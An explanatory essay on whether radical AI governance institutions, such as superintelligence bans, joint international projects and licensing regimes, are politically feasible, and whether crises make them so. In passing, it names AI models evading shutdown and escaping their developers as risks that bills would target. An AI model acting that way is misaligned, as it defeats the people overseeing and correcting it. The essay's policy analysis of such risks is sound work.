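# Political feasibility of unconventional AI governance institutions, and whether crises make them possible

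## The range of acceptable policy and the idea that crises widen it

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence go well beyond what governments will now accept. Some would set up a treaty body to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Others would have states build the most advanced AI together in one international project. These institutions are unconventional in that no government able to create them supports them, and at most a small minority of its legislators do.

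People who favour these institutions have to explain how one could come about. A common answer is that a crisis, such as a bad enough accident, would make governments agree to things they now refuse to discuss. Whether that is right depends partly on what holds proposals back in ordinary times. The best-known explanation is the Overton window.

### Overton's window

Joseph Overton was an engineer turned policy analyst at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he came up with the idea of a window of acceptable policies to explain what a think tank is for. As The New Republic pointed out, he never wrote the idea down, and he died in a plane crash in 2003, so the published versions come from his colleagues. The Center's earliest article on it for general readers is by Russell (2006), a former intern, who asks the reader to picture a yardstick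 standing on end, with every possible policy on one topic marked along it. Lehman (2009), who with other colleagues named the window after Overton, explains that the scale runs from less free at the bottom to more free at the top. Overton made it vertical so that nobody would confuse it with left and right.

The Mackinac Center's range of schooling policies runs from compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools to no government policy on attendance, with charter schools, vouchers and regulated home schooling in between. The window is the stretch of neighbouring policies within this range that politicians can safely back at a given moment; only these are acceptable. In a 2010 article for the Mackinac Center, Lehman defined an acceptable policy narrowly, as one that officeholders believe they can support and still survive the next election. In common use, the window has a slightly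 looser meaning, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without looking extreme.

The window can slide, widen or shrink. According to the Center, politicians rarely move it. They find out where it is and stay inside, while think tanks, churches, media and social movements try to shape public beliefs. Lehman says social change comes first, then political change, then policy change. According to Russell, Overton concluded that the Center should educate lawmakers and the public and avoid direct advocacy. Overton's usual example was charter schools in Michigan, which no politician there could seriously contemplate in the 1980s but which were well established by 2006. The bottom edge of the window had also risen, so restricting home schooling had become the risky position.

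In an interview that the Mackinac Center summarised, Lehman gave two more examples, same-sex marriage and Michigan's right-to-work law, which let workers in unionised jobs opt out of paying dues. He said both went from being treated as jokes to being law in about a decade. Polling suggests the shift on marriage took longer. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for legal same-sex marriage at 27% of American adults in 1996 and 71% in 2022. Support had dropped to 65% by May 2026, mostly because Republican support fell from 55% to 37%.

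Republicans passed Michigan's law in a lame-duck session in 2012, Bridge Michigan reported, and Democrats repealed it on party-line votes in 2023, within months of winning the governorship and both chambers. The timing of the 2012 vote fits poorly with Overton's account. Legislators passed the law just after an election, when voters could not punish anyone for nearly two years, so its passage is weaker evidence of public acceptance than the Center suggests.

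### Where the idea falls short

Some policies fall on a single scale. Lehman's example in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* is tax rates, which run from zero to 100 percent. Most AI proposals can't be ordered this way. A treaty banning superintelligence and an international project to build it would sit close together on Overton's scale because both call for a great deal of government, but a supporter of the ban may well consider the project the worst option.

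There is no agreed way to measure the window either. Lehman calls its bounds "a judgment call". Researchers who needed numbers have invented their own measures. Two recent ones differ, and neither would help a legislator decide whether an AI bill is safe to sponsor. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) simulates people who pay a penalty for voicing an attitude outside the window. It uses two windows at once, one with a fixed width and one that stretches to the most extreme attitudes each person remembers others expressing. *POW* (2025), a study of language models, treats the window as the area that a model's possible answers cover on a two-axis map of politics, and finds that Meta's Llama models came to cover up to half of that map.

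Lehman replies that elected officials have a feel for what voters will accept, since they got into office by working it out. Some evidence counts against this. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public support for a set of policies, then compared more than 10,000 estimates with opinion surveys. The politicians did better than random guessing but hardly better than ordinary citizens. They regularly misjudged which side the majority was on, and were no more accurate about their own party's voters than about the general public.

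This does not refute Lehman outright, because guessing a percentage isn't quite the same skill as sensing which vote would lose you your seat. But his 2010 definition rests on what officeholders believe they can survive. If their beliefs are this inaccurate, legislators could keep avoiding a proposal that is popular enough to be safe. Their picture of the public would then need to change, and a good poll might change it faster than a social movement.

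There may also be more than one window. The New Republic argued during the 2016 presidential campaign that Republicans and Democrats each have their own and that the country as a whole has none. Gallup's 2026 figures on marriage fit that view, with 87% of Democrats in favour and 37% of Republicans. People also disagree about what moves a window. The Center says persuasion does, while the popular view, which Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* attacks, is that extreme demands make lesser ones look moderate.

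Overton's picture includes only one barrier to policy, public opinion. For AI, its most important omission is veto points, places where a single actor can stop a proposal. Real decision processes have many of them. A court can strike a law down, a ministry can delay it, and firms can lobby against it or threaten to leave. The marriage case shows how much can depend on people other than legislators. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) describes how court rulings and state laws spread recognition across most of the country over twelve years, until the Supreme Court extended it everywhere in 2015. Supreme Court justices never face an election. An international institution also needs the agreement of foreign governments, so an American president could not commit China to an AI treaty even with the support of the entire American electorate.

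### Hard and soft constraints

Philosophers have a broader notion, political feasibility, that makes room for all of these obstacles. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat it as a relation between agents, what they do, and the outcomes they pursue in a particular historical setting. They propose two tests, one for whether something can happen at all and one for comparing how feasible different things are. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes them as probabilities. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some person or organised group has an action A open to them that gives O any chance:

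BF(O) if and only if there is an A such that P(O | A) > 0

How feasible O is, as a matter of degree, is its probability given the best action anyone has available:

SF(O) = P(O | best A)

Hard constraints determine whether an outcome is feasible at all, and soft constraints determine how feasible it is. Hard constraints include logic, the laws of nature, and temporary limits such as the total size of a budget or workforce. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make an outcome less likely but that people can change. If an AI treaty relied on a chip inspection method that nobody had invented, the lack of a method would be a hard constraint until someone invented one, while a chip company's opposition to the treaty would be a soft constraint.

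The philosopher David Wiens objects that the distinction between hard and soft limits does not hold up, because the supposedly soft ones depend on money, institutional capacity and even motivation, all of which are finite. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some economic limits can be hard without all of them being hard. Silva argues that the United States has the resources for cheaper and better healthcare, and that the obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could overcome. That seems right, but Wiens's objection still holds in part. Campaigners have limited time and money, so two reforms that are each feasible alone may not be feasible together.

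In judging what is feasible for an agent, Lawford-Smith ignores that agent's own motivation but counts everyone else's. If a senator could help a bill pass by voting for it, her reluctance does not make that less feasible for her. For campaigners seeking her vote, the same reluctance is a soft constraint, and possibly a severe one. Silva goes further and holds that a senator's likely defeat at the next election, the risk on which Overton based his theory, has no bearing on what is feasible for her, because it is a risk she would run and not an obstacle to the vote.

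One view is about what lawmakers are able to do, and the other is about what they can be expected to do. Arguments about AI institutions are usually about the latter. In this sense, a proposal's political feasibility is how likely governments are to adopt and keep it if capable people work for it, given who must agree to it.

Lawford-Smith divides feasibility into accessibility (somebody can bring the outcome about) and stability (the outcome lasts). She acknowledges that some philosophers would drop stability from the definition and treat a short life as a reason not to pursue the outcome. Prohibition in the United States was accessible but not stable, and Lehman attributes its failure to a movement too weak to sustain it. Michigan's right-to-work law lasted about a decade. Lehman thinks the most durable policies are those backed by strong social movements. If he is right, institutions created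 in a crisis are especially hard to keep, because a frightened legislature can create one in weeks, before it has a constituency that would defend it ten years later.

### Friedman's remark and the crisis hypothesis

In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do when it comes depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of thinkers like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became politically inevitable. Russell quoted that last point as a summary of Overton's theory but left out the part about crises. The omission matters because a think tank following Russell would persuade people until the window moved, while one following Friedman would draft plans and wait for a crisis.

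Lehman has since brought crises back into his account of the range of acceptable policy. In The Daily Wire, he gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed businesses, banned travel and limited gatherings. He says the public would not have tolerated these measures a few weeks earlier. In the philosophers' terms, the pandemic rapidly relaxed soft constraints by changing what other people wanted and would tolerate.

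Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is hard to defend. Slow Boring's account of same-sex marriage attributes its success to years of public argument and a clever litigation strategy, and includes no crisis. A weaker claim, called the crisis hypothesis, is the one worth testing. It holds that crises cause reforms that governments would otherwise have adopted later or not at all. Friedman's remark that what gets done in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around" is a separate claim, and it could be true even if plenty of reform happens in calm times.

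The phrase "actual or perceived" also makes the claim hard to test. If a perceived crisis is enough, anyone looking back can find one before almost any reform. A fair test has to identify crises without considering what followed, and it has to include those that no reform followed.

Three terms need fixing before anyone can count anything:

- A **crisis** is an event or period that decision-makers see as a serious threat demanding an urgent response. The first months of COVID-19 were one.
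- A **focusing event** is sudden, visible and harmful, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time, as they did when the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989.
- A **warning shot** falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger believable. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed about 800 people and gave health officials reason to expect a worse coronavirus.

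One event can be all of these, but a long recession can be a crisis without being a focusing event. In AI, even definitions of an "incident" vary significantly, according to an OECD finding cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The paper also notes that a researcher named Nguyen has tried to separate incidents from emergencies and crises.

Hopes for AI governance often rest on warning shots, or limited disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common prediction that such a "Chernobyl moment" would push rival developers to cooperate, and argues that it probably wouldn't. In its model of a race to build general AI, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so increasing that harm doesn't affect either one's decision about whether to deploy first. A warning shot slows the race only if it is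 severe enough to make governments change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for the damage. The result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and a race in which second place is also valuable might go differently. Political scientists have other models, such as the policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

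Several kinds of evidence can test the predictions of models like these, each with different weaknesses. Statistical studies can test whether reform is more frequent after crises than at other times, but the reforms they count are rarely as radical as an AI treaty. Historical cases, such as the attempt after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control, show who blocked what and when, but historians pick their cases already knowing how they ended. Opinion polls measure how much the public would tolerate, which is Overton's constraint, but leave out the other veto points. Experiments can isolate how a single radical proposal changes people's views of a milder one, though usually over minutes or days, whereas the window is supposed to move over years. The record of AI policy since 2022 is the most direct evidence but also the shortest. Scenario exercises can reveal which plans and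 powers officials would lack in an emergency, but players risk nothing by agreeing to a treaty.

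## Proposed AI institutions that governments do not yet accept

Governments have already set up many bodies to deal with AI, but most of them only coordinate. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, sorts possible AI institutions by purpose into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators. Coordinators, such as the G20 and NATO, help members share work and find common positions. The proposals that governments do not yet accept mostly call for investigators with the power to stop a company, or for a developer that would build AI on behalf of several states. Stix does not cover cooperation theory, but securing cooperation is the main difficulty for these designs, because each depends on a powerful party agreeing to be inspected or to give something up.

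### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and let the coalition's technical body monitor them. People could keep using existing models. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations,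 ten times the treaty's limit for training runs.

Counting operations only works if inspectors know where the chips are. Members would therefore register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Some arithmetic shows why the limit is so small. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training, so 16 of them manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. A group working in secret just under the registration limit would reach the ceiling after

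10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

which is about five years. It would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring starts, in 18 days. A government that hid many such clusters and linked them could go faster, and for that reason the draft also has inspectors follow chips from the factory.

No treaty body now tracks AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the United States can lose track of chips on that scale despite its export controls, a treaty body would have to start by counting the existing chips, and could not be sure its count was complete.

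Better algorithms are a second weak point. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. At that pace, 10²⁴ operations would achieve two years after signing what required eight times as many on the day of signing. So the draft also forbids research that makes training more efficient or verification harder. Enforcing this ban would be much harder than counting chips, and many scientists would object to it on principle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that progress in AI could make their agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not exist. No government backs it. The United States and China would both have to consent, and if the US president submitted the agreement as a treaty, 67 of the 100 senators would have to approve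 it.

States that refused to join would first face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. Critics say this would risk war between nuclear powers. MIRI answers that a state would be tempted to attack anyway if it really believed a rival's project could kill everyone, and that agreed rules make the threat more predictable. This argument is persuasive only to people who already share MIRI's estimate of the danger.

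A milder idea is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested one in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Projects above some level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and limit deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the same year that he favoured the idea of such an agency but that only member states could create it.

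A faithful copy of the IAEA for AI would be weakest in the United States and China, the two countries whose laboratories most need inspecting. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which inspections to accept. The agency cannot punish anyone. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way around this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). In their scheme, an international body certifies whole countries, and members refuse to import products that rely on AI from countries that fail certification. This would punish those countries without a Security Council vote, but members would have to be willing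 to apply the rule to a large trading partner.

### A joint project

Other designs would permit advanced AI development only as a joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes the purest version, which is now mostly of historical interest. A single, highly secure laboratory, supported by its member states, would be the only place in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the laboratory's benefits. The paper explicitly leaves out political feasibility.

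Miotti has since changed his proposal. He now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, and in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* he calls for a coalition of strong countries that ban it at home and make sure nobody else builds it. He adds that this does not mean a global regulator. The plan no longer includes a world monopoly or the laboratory itself, and national governments keep all the power. Miotti has scaled the institution back towards what states might accept while keeping the prohibition as strict as before, which campaigners rarely do.

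The proposal for a "CERN for AI" has lasted better, perhaps because the phrase can describe many different plans. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which pay according to national income and have one vote each in its council. Some advocates want an AI laboratory run the same way, with shared computers and open research. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the name in February 2025 for a plan to subsidise very large computing centres in partnership with companies. That plan has official backing, but it includes no joint laboratory and restricts no one. CERN itself never had to stop physicists elsewhere from building accelerators. A CERN for AI that also left private laboratories alone would need only the consent of the countries paying for it, but it would do little about a race to develop AI.

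William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, use a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, which gave the American participant, the company Comsat, about 61 percent of the vote at the start. Its share fell as other countries joined and invested. Under this model, the United States would lead an AI project with its allies, who would get a stake, a vote and access to the results in return for money, chips or support.

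The proposal is appealing because it asks little of the country with the most to lose. The United States would start with control and gradually give some of it up, whereas MAGIC would have required it to hand over everything on the first day. Intelsat's history also shows the proposal's weakness, since the Soviet Union stayed out and built a rival system, Intersputnik. Having two satellite networks harmed nobody, but two blocs racing to build superintelligence would be a larger version of the race that the project was supposed to end.

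The other big objection to a joint project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controls the only advanced AI in the world, or in the West, may not need anyone else's cooperation for long. Hadshar herself, with Tom Davidson, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western efforts would probably be a mistake, mainly for this reason. Competing firms check each other, and a government would find it harder to seize them all. Defenders of a joint project reply that the present course could end with one company controlling the only advanced AI and answering to its shareholders, and that a board of many governments is harder to capture than a board of directors. Much depends on where the data centres are. If they are all in Texas, weighted voting protects the other members only as long as the American government respects the vote. Spreading the hardware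 and the model's files among several countries would make a seizure harder, but it would also give spies more places to steal from.

### The bills to ban superintelligence

The best-known national design is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the banned technology as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill they introduced three weeks later narrowed the first part of this definition to AI that "exceeds" people across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

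The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this penalty as a legal action that dissolves the firm and cancels its charter. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

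Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has the support of some employees at the companies it would regulate. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. The newspaper also considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

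Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticizes the bill's definitions. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would outlaw any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them would make it a crime to develop, possess, fund or deploy the system. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors complained in their own press release that existing models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues that, on that description, the bill would ban systems that leading laboratories use today because of what later systems might do. He adds that the penalties would apply to people who were merely reckless.

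The point about reckless violations is the weaker one, since criminal law often punishes recklessness when the harm is grave enough, as with manslaughter. It becomes serious when combined with the vague definitions, because a developer who cannot tell which models are covered cannot tell which risks a prudent person would avoid. Supporters could say that the bill is meant to catch today's most advanced research systems, because it would pause advanced development in any case. But banning possession of existing tools goes further than pausing new work, and Sanders and Casar have promoted the bill mostly as a ban on machines that people cannot control. Legislators who liked that description could be alarmed by the text. Casar himself seems to recognize that a narrower bill would be easier to pass. Schlangen reports that he told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement,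 in which AI builds better AI, might attract Republicans.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's criticism is harder to dismiss because he wants an AI agency and is open to a pause. In Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he objects that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the bill makes too little allowance for how hard it is to measure whether a machine exceeds people, and that authoritarians could exploit the ambiguity. He was writing on 3 September, when only the summary was public. The later change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" makes the ban slightly narrower, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because someone would still have to determine whether a machine exceeds people in "most domains".

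Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. It would allow systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if their developers showed a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that the systems were aligned and under control. As long as no developer can show this, the rule has the same effect as a ban. Congress would have to pass another law to end the prohibition in the Sanders-Casar bill, while a developer could end the one under Aguirre's rule by producing evidence. That possibility gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, but the authority would face enormous pressure to accept weak evidence.

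The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, responded to the announcement with a blunter criticism, arguing that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families. Miotti answers that prohibiting superintelligence leaves other AI alone, and that ControlAI has been showing congressional offices in both parties a draft written that way. Schlangen disputes that the Sanders-Casar text leaves other AI alone.

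Britain also has a bill, which Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026 with support from several parties. ControlAI promotes it as its own. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to advocate an international ban. According to Miotti, more than 70 parliamentarians have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt it. It is not a government bill, and contested bills of that kind seldom become law without the government's help.

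A British ban on superintelligence work would matter more than the country's size suggests because Google DeepMind is based in London, but supporters mainly want it as a first step to a treaty. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain is well placed to lead because it regulated in vitro fertilisation early, hosted the first AI safety summit, and helped negotiate the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and landmines. He wants work on superintelligence paused until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. He points out that 98 percent of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. But chemical weapons were of limited use to well-equipped armies by the 1990s, so states gave up little, whereas many governments expect superintelligence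 to bring enormous wealth and military strength.

### What about China?

Opponents of all these bans argue that if American and British firms stop while Chinese firms continue, a ban gives away the lead and prevents nothing. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A unilateral pause of a year or two could well use up that lead, though some of it might survive if Chinese developers have relied on learning from American models.

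Sanders answers by citing Ronald Reagan, who disliked communism intensely but still signed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Miotti's answer is bilateral agreements backed by "credible deterrence" and verified through Western control of the chips that frontier training needs. The two answers do not fit together easily, because Reagan and Gorbachev both had missiles to give up, whereas Beijing would see a ban enforced through Western control of chips as a plan to keep China behind. Every advance in Chinese chipmaking also weakens that control. Neither answer helps much while the American president opposes the policy. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

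The underlying disagreement is about whether the country that wins the race would benefit. People who think a superintelligence would obey its builders usually find the China argument decisive, because coming second could mean permanent subordination. Those who think nobody can yet control one see no benefit in finishing first, and so no reason for either country to race. Amodei, who is somewhere between the two, has argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and also that the democracies should use some of their lead to slow down.

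### Public ownership and state projects

Some proposals would change who owns the AI laboratories. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced legislation for a sovereign wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The shares would carry voting rights. Compliance would be easy to check, since counting shares is far easier than inspecting a training run. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author agree with Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI, but completely disagree with his remedy. A government that owned half of an AI company would make money when the company grew, which would create a conflict of interest if it also had to decide when to stop the company.

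Full nationalisation has appeared in a bill only as something to study. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to the text published by congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for oversight if superintelligence seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". An official assigned to draft a plan for taking over the laboratories would have it ready if asked, even if no senator ever voted for nationalisation.

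A radical state project can also aim to speed up AI development rather than restrict it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The government would have funded private companies through long contracts and given AI supplies priority in defence orders. This proposal came from a more official source than MIRI's treaty, which would slow development.

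### Licences, inspectors and a waiting period

The bills with better prospects would regulate the laboratories but leave them in private hands. Three were competing in Congress by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

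The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that, under that version, an under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to examine AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Larger developers would have greater duties. The bill would also have set uniform national standards. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said it would federalise the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's name on it. The revised version leaves stronger state laws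 in place, as do the other two bills, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It also contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as in FRONTIER. Schiff, a California Democrat, told a conference in October that voluntary promises cannot hold because each company fears falling behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as saying there is "too much of a collective action problem". Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it would be a smaller change than it sounds.

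Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what Casar wants from his skinny bill. They think the draft's biggest flaw is that most of it would take effect too late. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once,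 but most other provisions would not begin for 18 months.

AI companies have also made proposals, including a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October, which Reuters described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only when grave harm was foreseeable and imminent, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale, although the test concerns future risk. The draft would also override some state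 laws.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline that was much stricter than the draft from his company, Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a company would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. The newest element is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

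The wait limits how many times a year the loop can repeat. If each model helps to build the next and training takes no time, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Real training takes weeks or months, so the true number would be lower. But the wait does not limit how much better each generation is. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made roughly this objection when he said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The obvious replies are the power to extend the wait and the mandatory thresholds, which could stop a dangerous model however long the company had waited. Both depend heavily on the agency's judgement.

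Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any agency has that judgement. They argue that regulators don't know how to tell in advance which models will prove dangerous, so approving models case by case would let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video startup, objects from the opposite side in Freedom Bunker. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow will protect those laboratories from newcomers. This second complaint is fairly weak, because the waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier and most startups never train one. His worry about officials is fair, and it applies more to a Department of Artificial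 Intelligence than to a waiting period.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, likes most of Amodei's outline but does not trust Anthropic. He notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the October draft, which does little of what Amodei now recommends. He says he would think well of the company again if it put significant resources into federal bills that carry out a strong version of Amodei's priorities, but he predicts it will keep opposing strong laws.

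### How close each design is to law

Scoring proposals by official backing is one way to compare them. Each one goes on the highest of four steps that it has reached:

1. Nobody in an official position backs it.
2. A public body, a senior official or a sitting legislator has published or endorsed it as a proposal.
3. A legislator has introduced it as a bill.
4. It is law in force.

| Design | Who would run it | Strongest power | Step |
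|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Coalition led by the US and China | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations | 1 |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | UN-style agency | Inspect and restrict large projects | 2 |
| MAGIC | Member states jointly | Monopoly on advanced AI | 1 |
| Project like Intelsat | US and allies, votes by investment | Build AI jointly | 1 |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban, pause, destroy systems | 3 |
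| Sobel bill | UK government | Ban superintelligence at home | 3 |
| Half-public ownership | Sovereign wealth fund | Vote as a shareholder | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Block dangerous models | 3 |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Refuse a licence | 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Block models, limit the pace of progress | 2 |
| Amodei outline | Unnamed federal agency | Block models, impose a waiting period | 1 |

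The Sanders-Casar ban gets a 3 because Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493, but no legislature has adopted it, which step 4 requires. The SAFE AI Act has a published text and three sitting sponsors, but it gets a 2 because it is still a discussion draft. Yet almost anyone who follows Congress would consider the SAFE AI Act more likely to pass, because it has a Republican backer and includes powers that two rival bills also contain. The ban scores higher because it has been introduced, which a single senator can do without anyone else's agreement.

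MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes another proposal on step 2. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for federal standards, continuous testing and a secure line to China for AI emergencies. The plan has no bill text, but Cantwell could chair the committee from January, so it may matter more than several entries on step 3.

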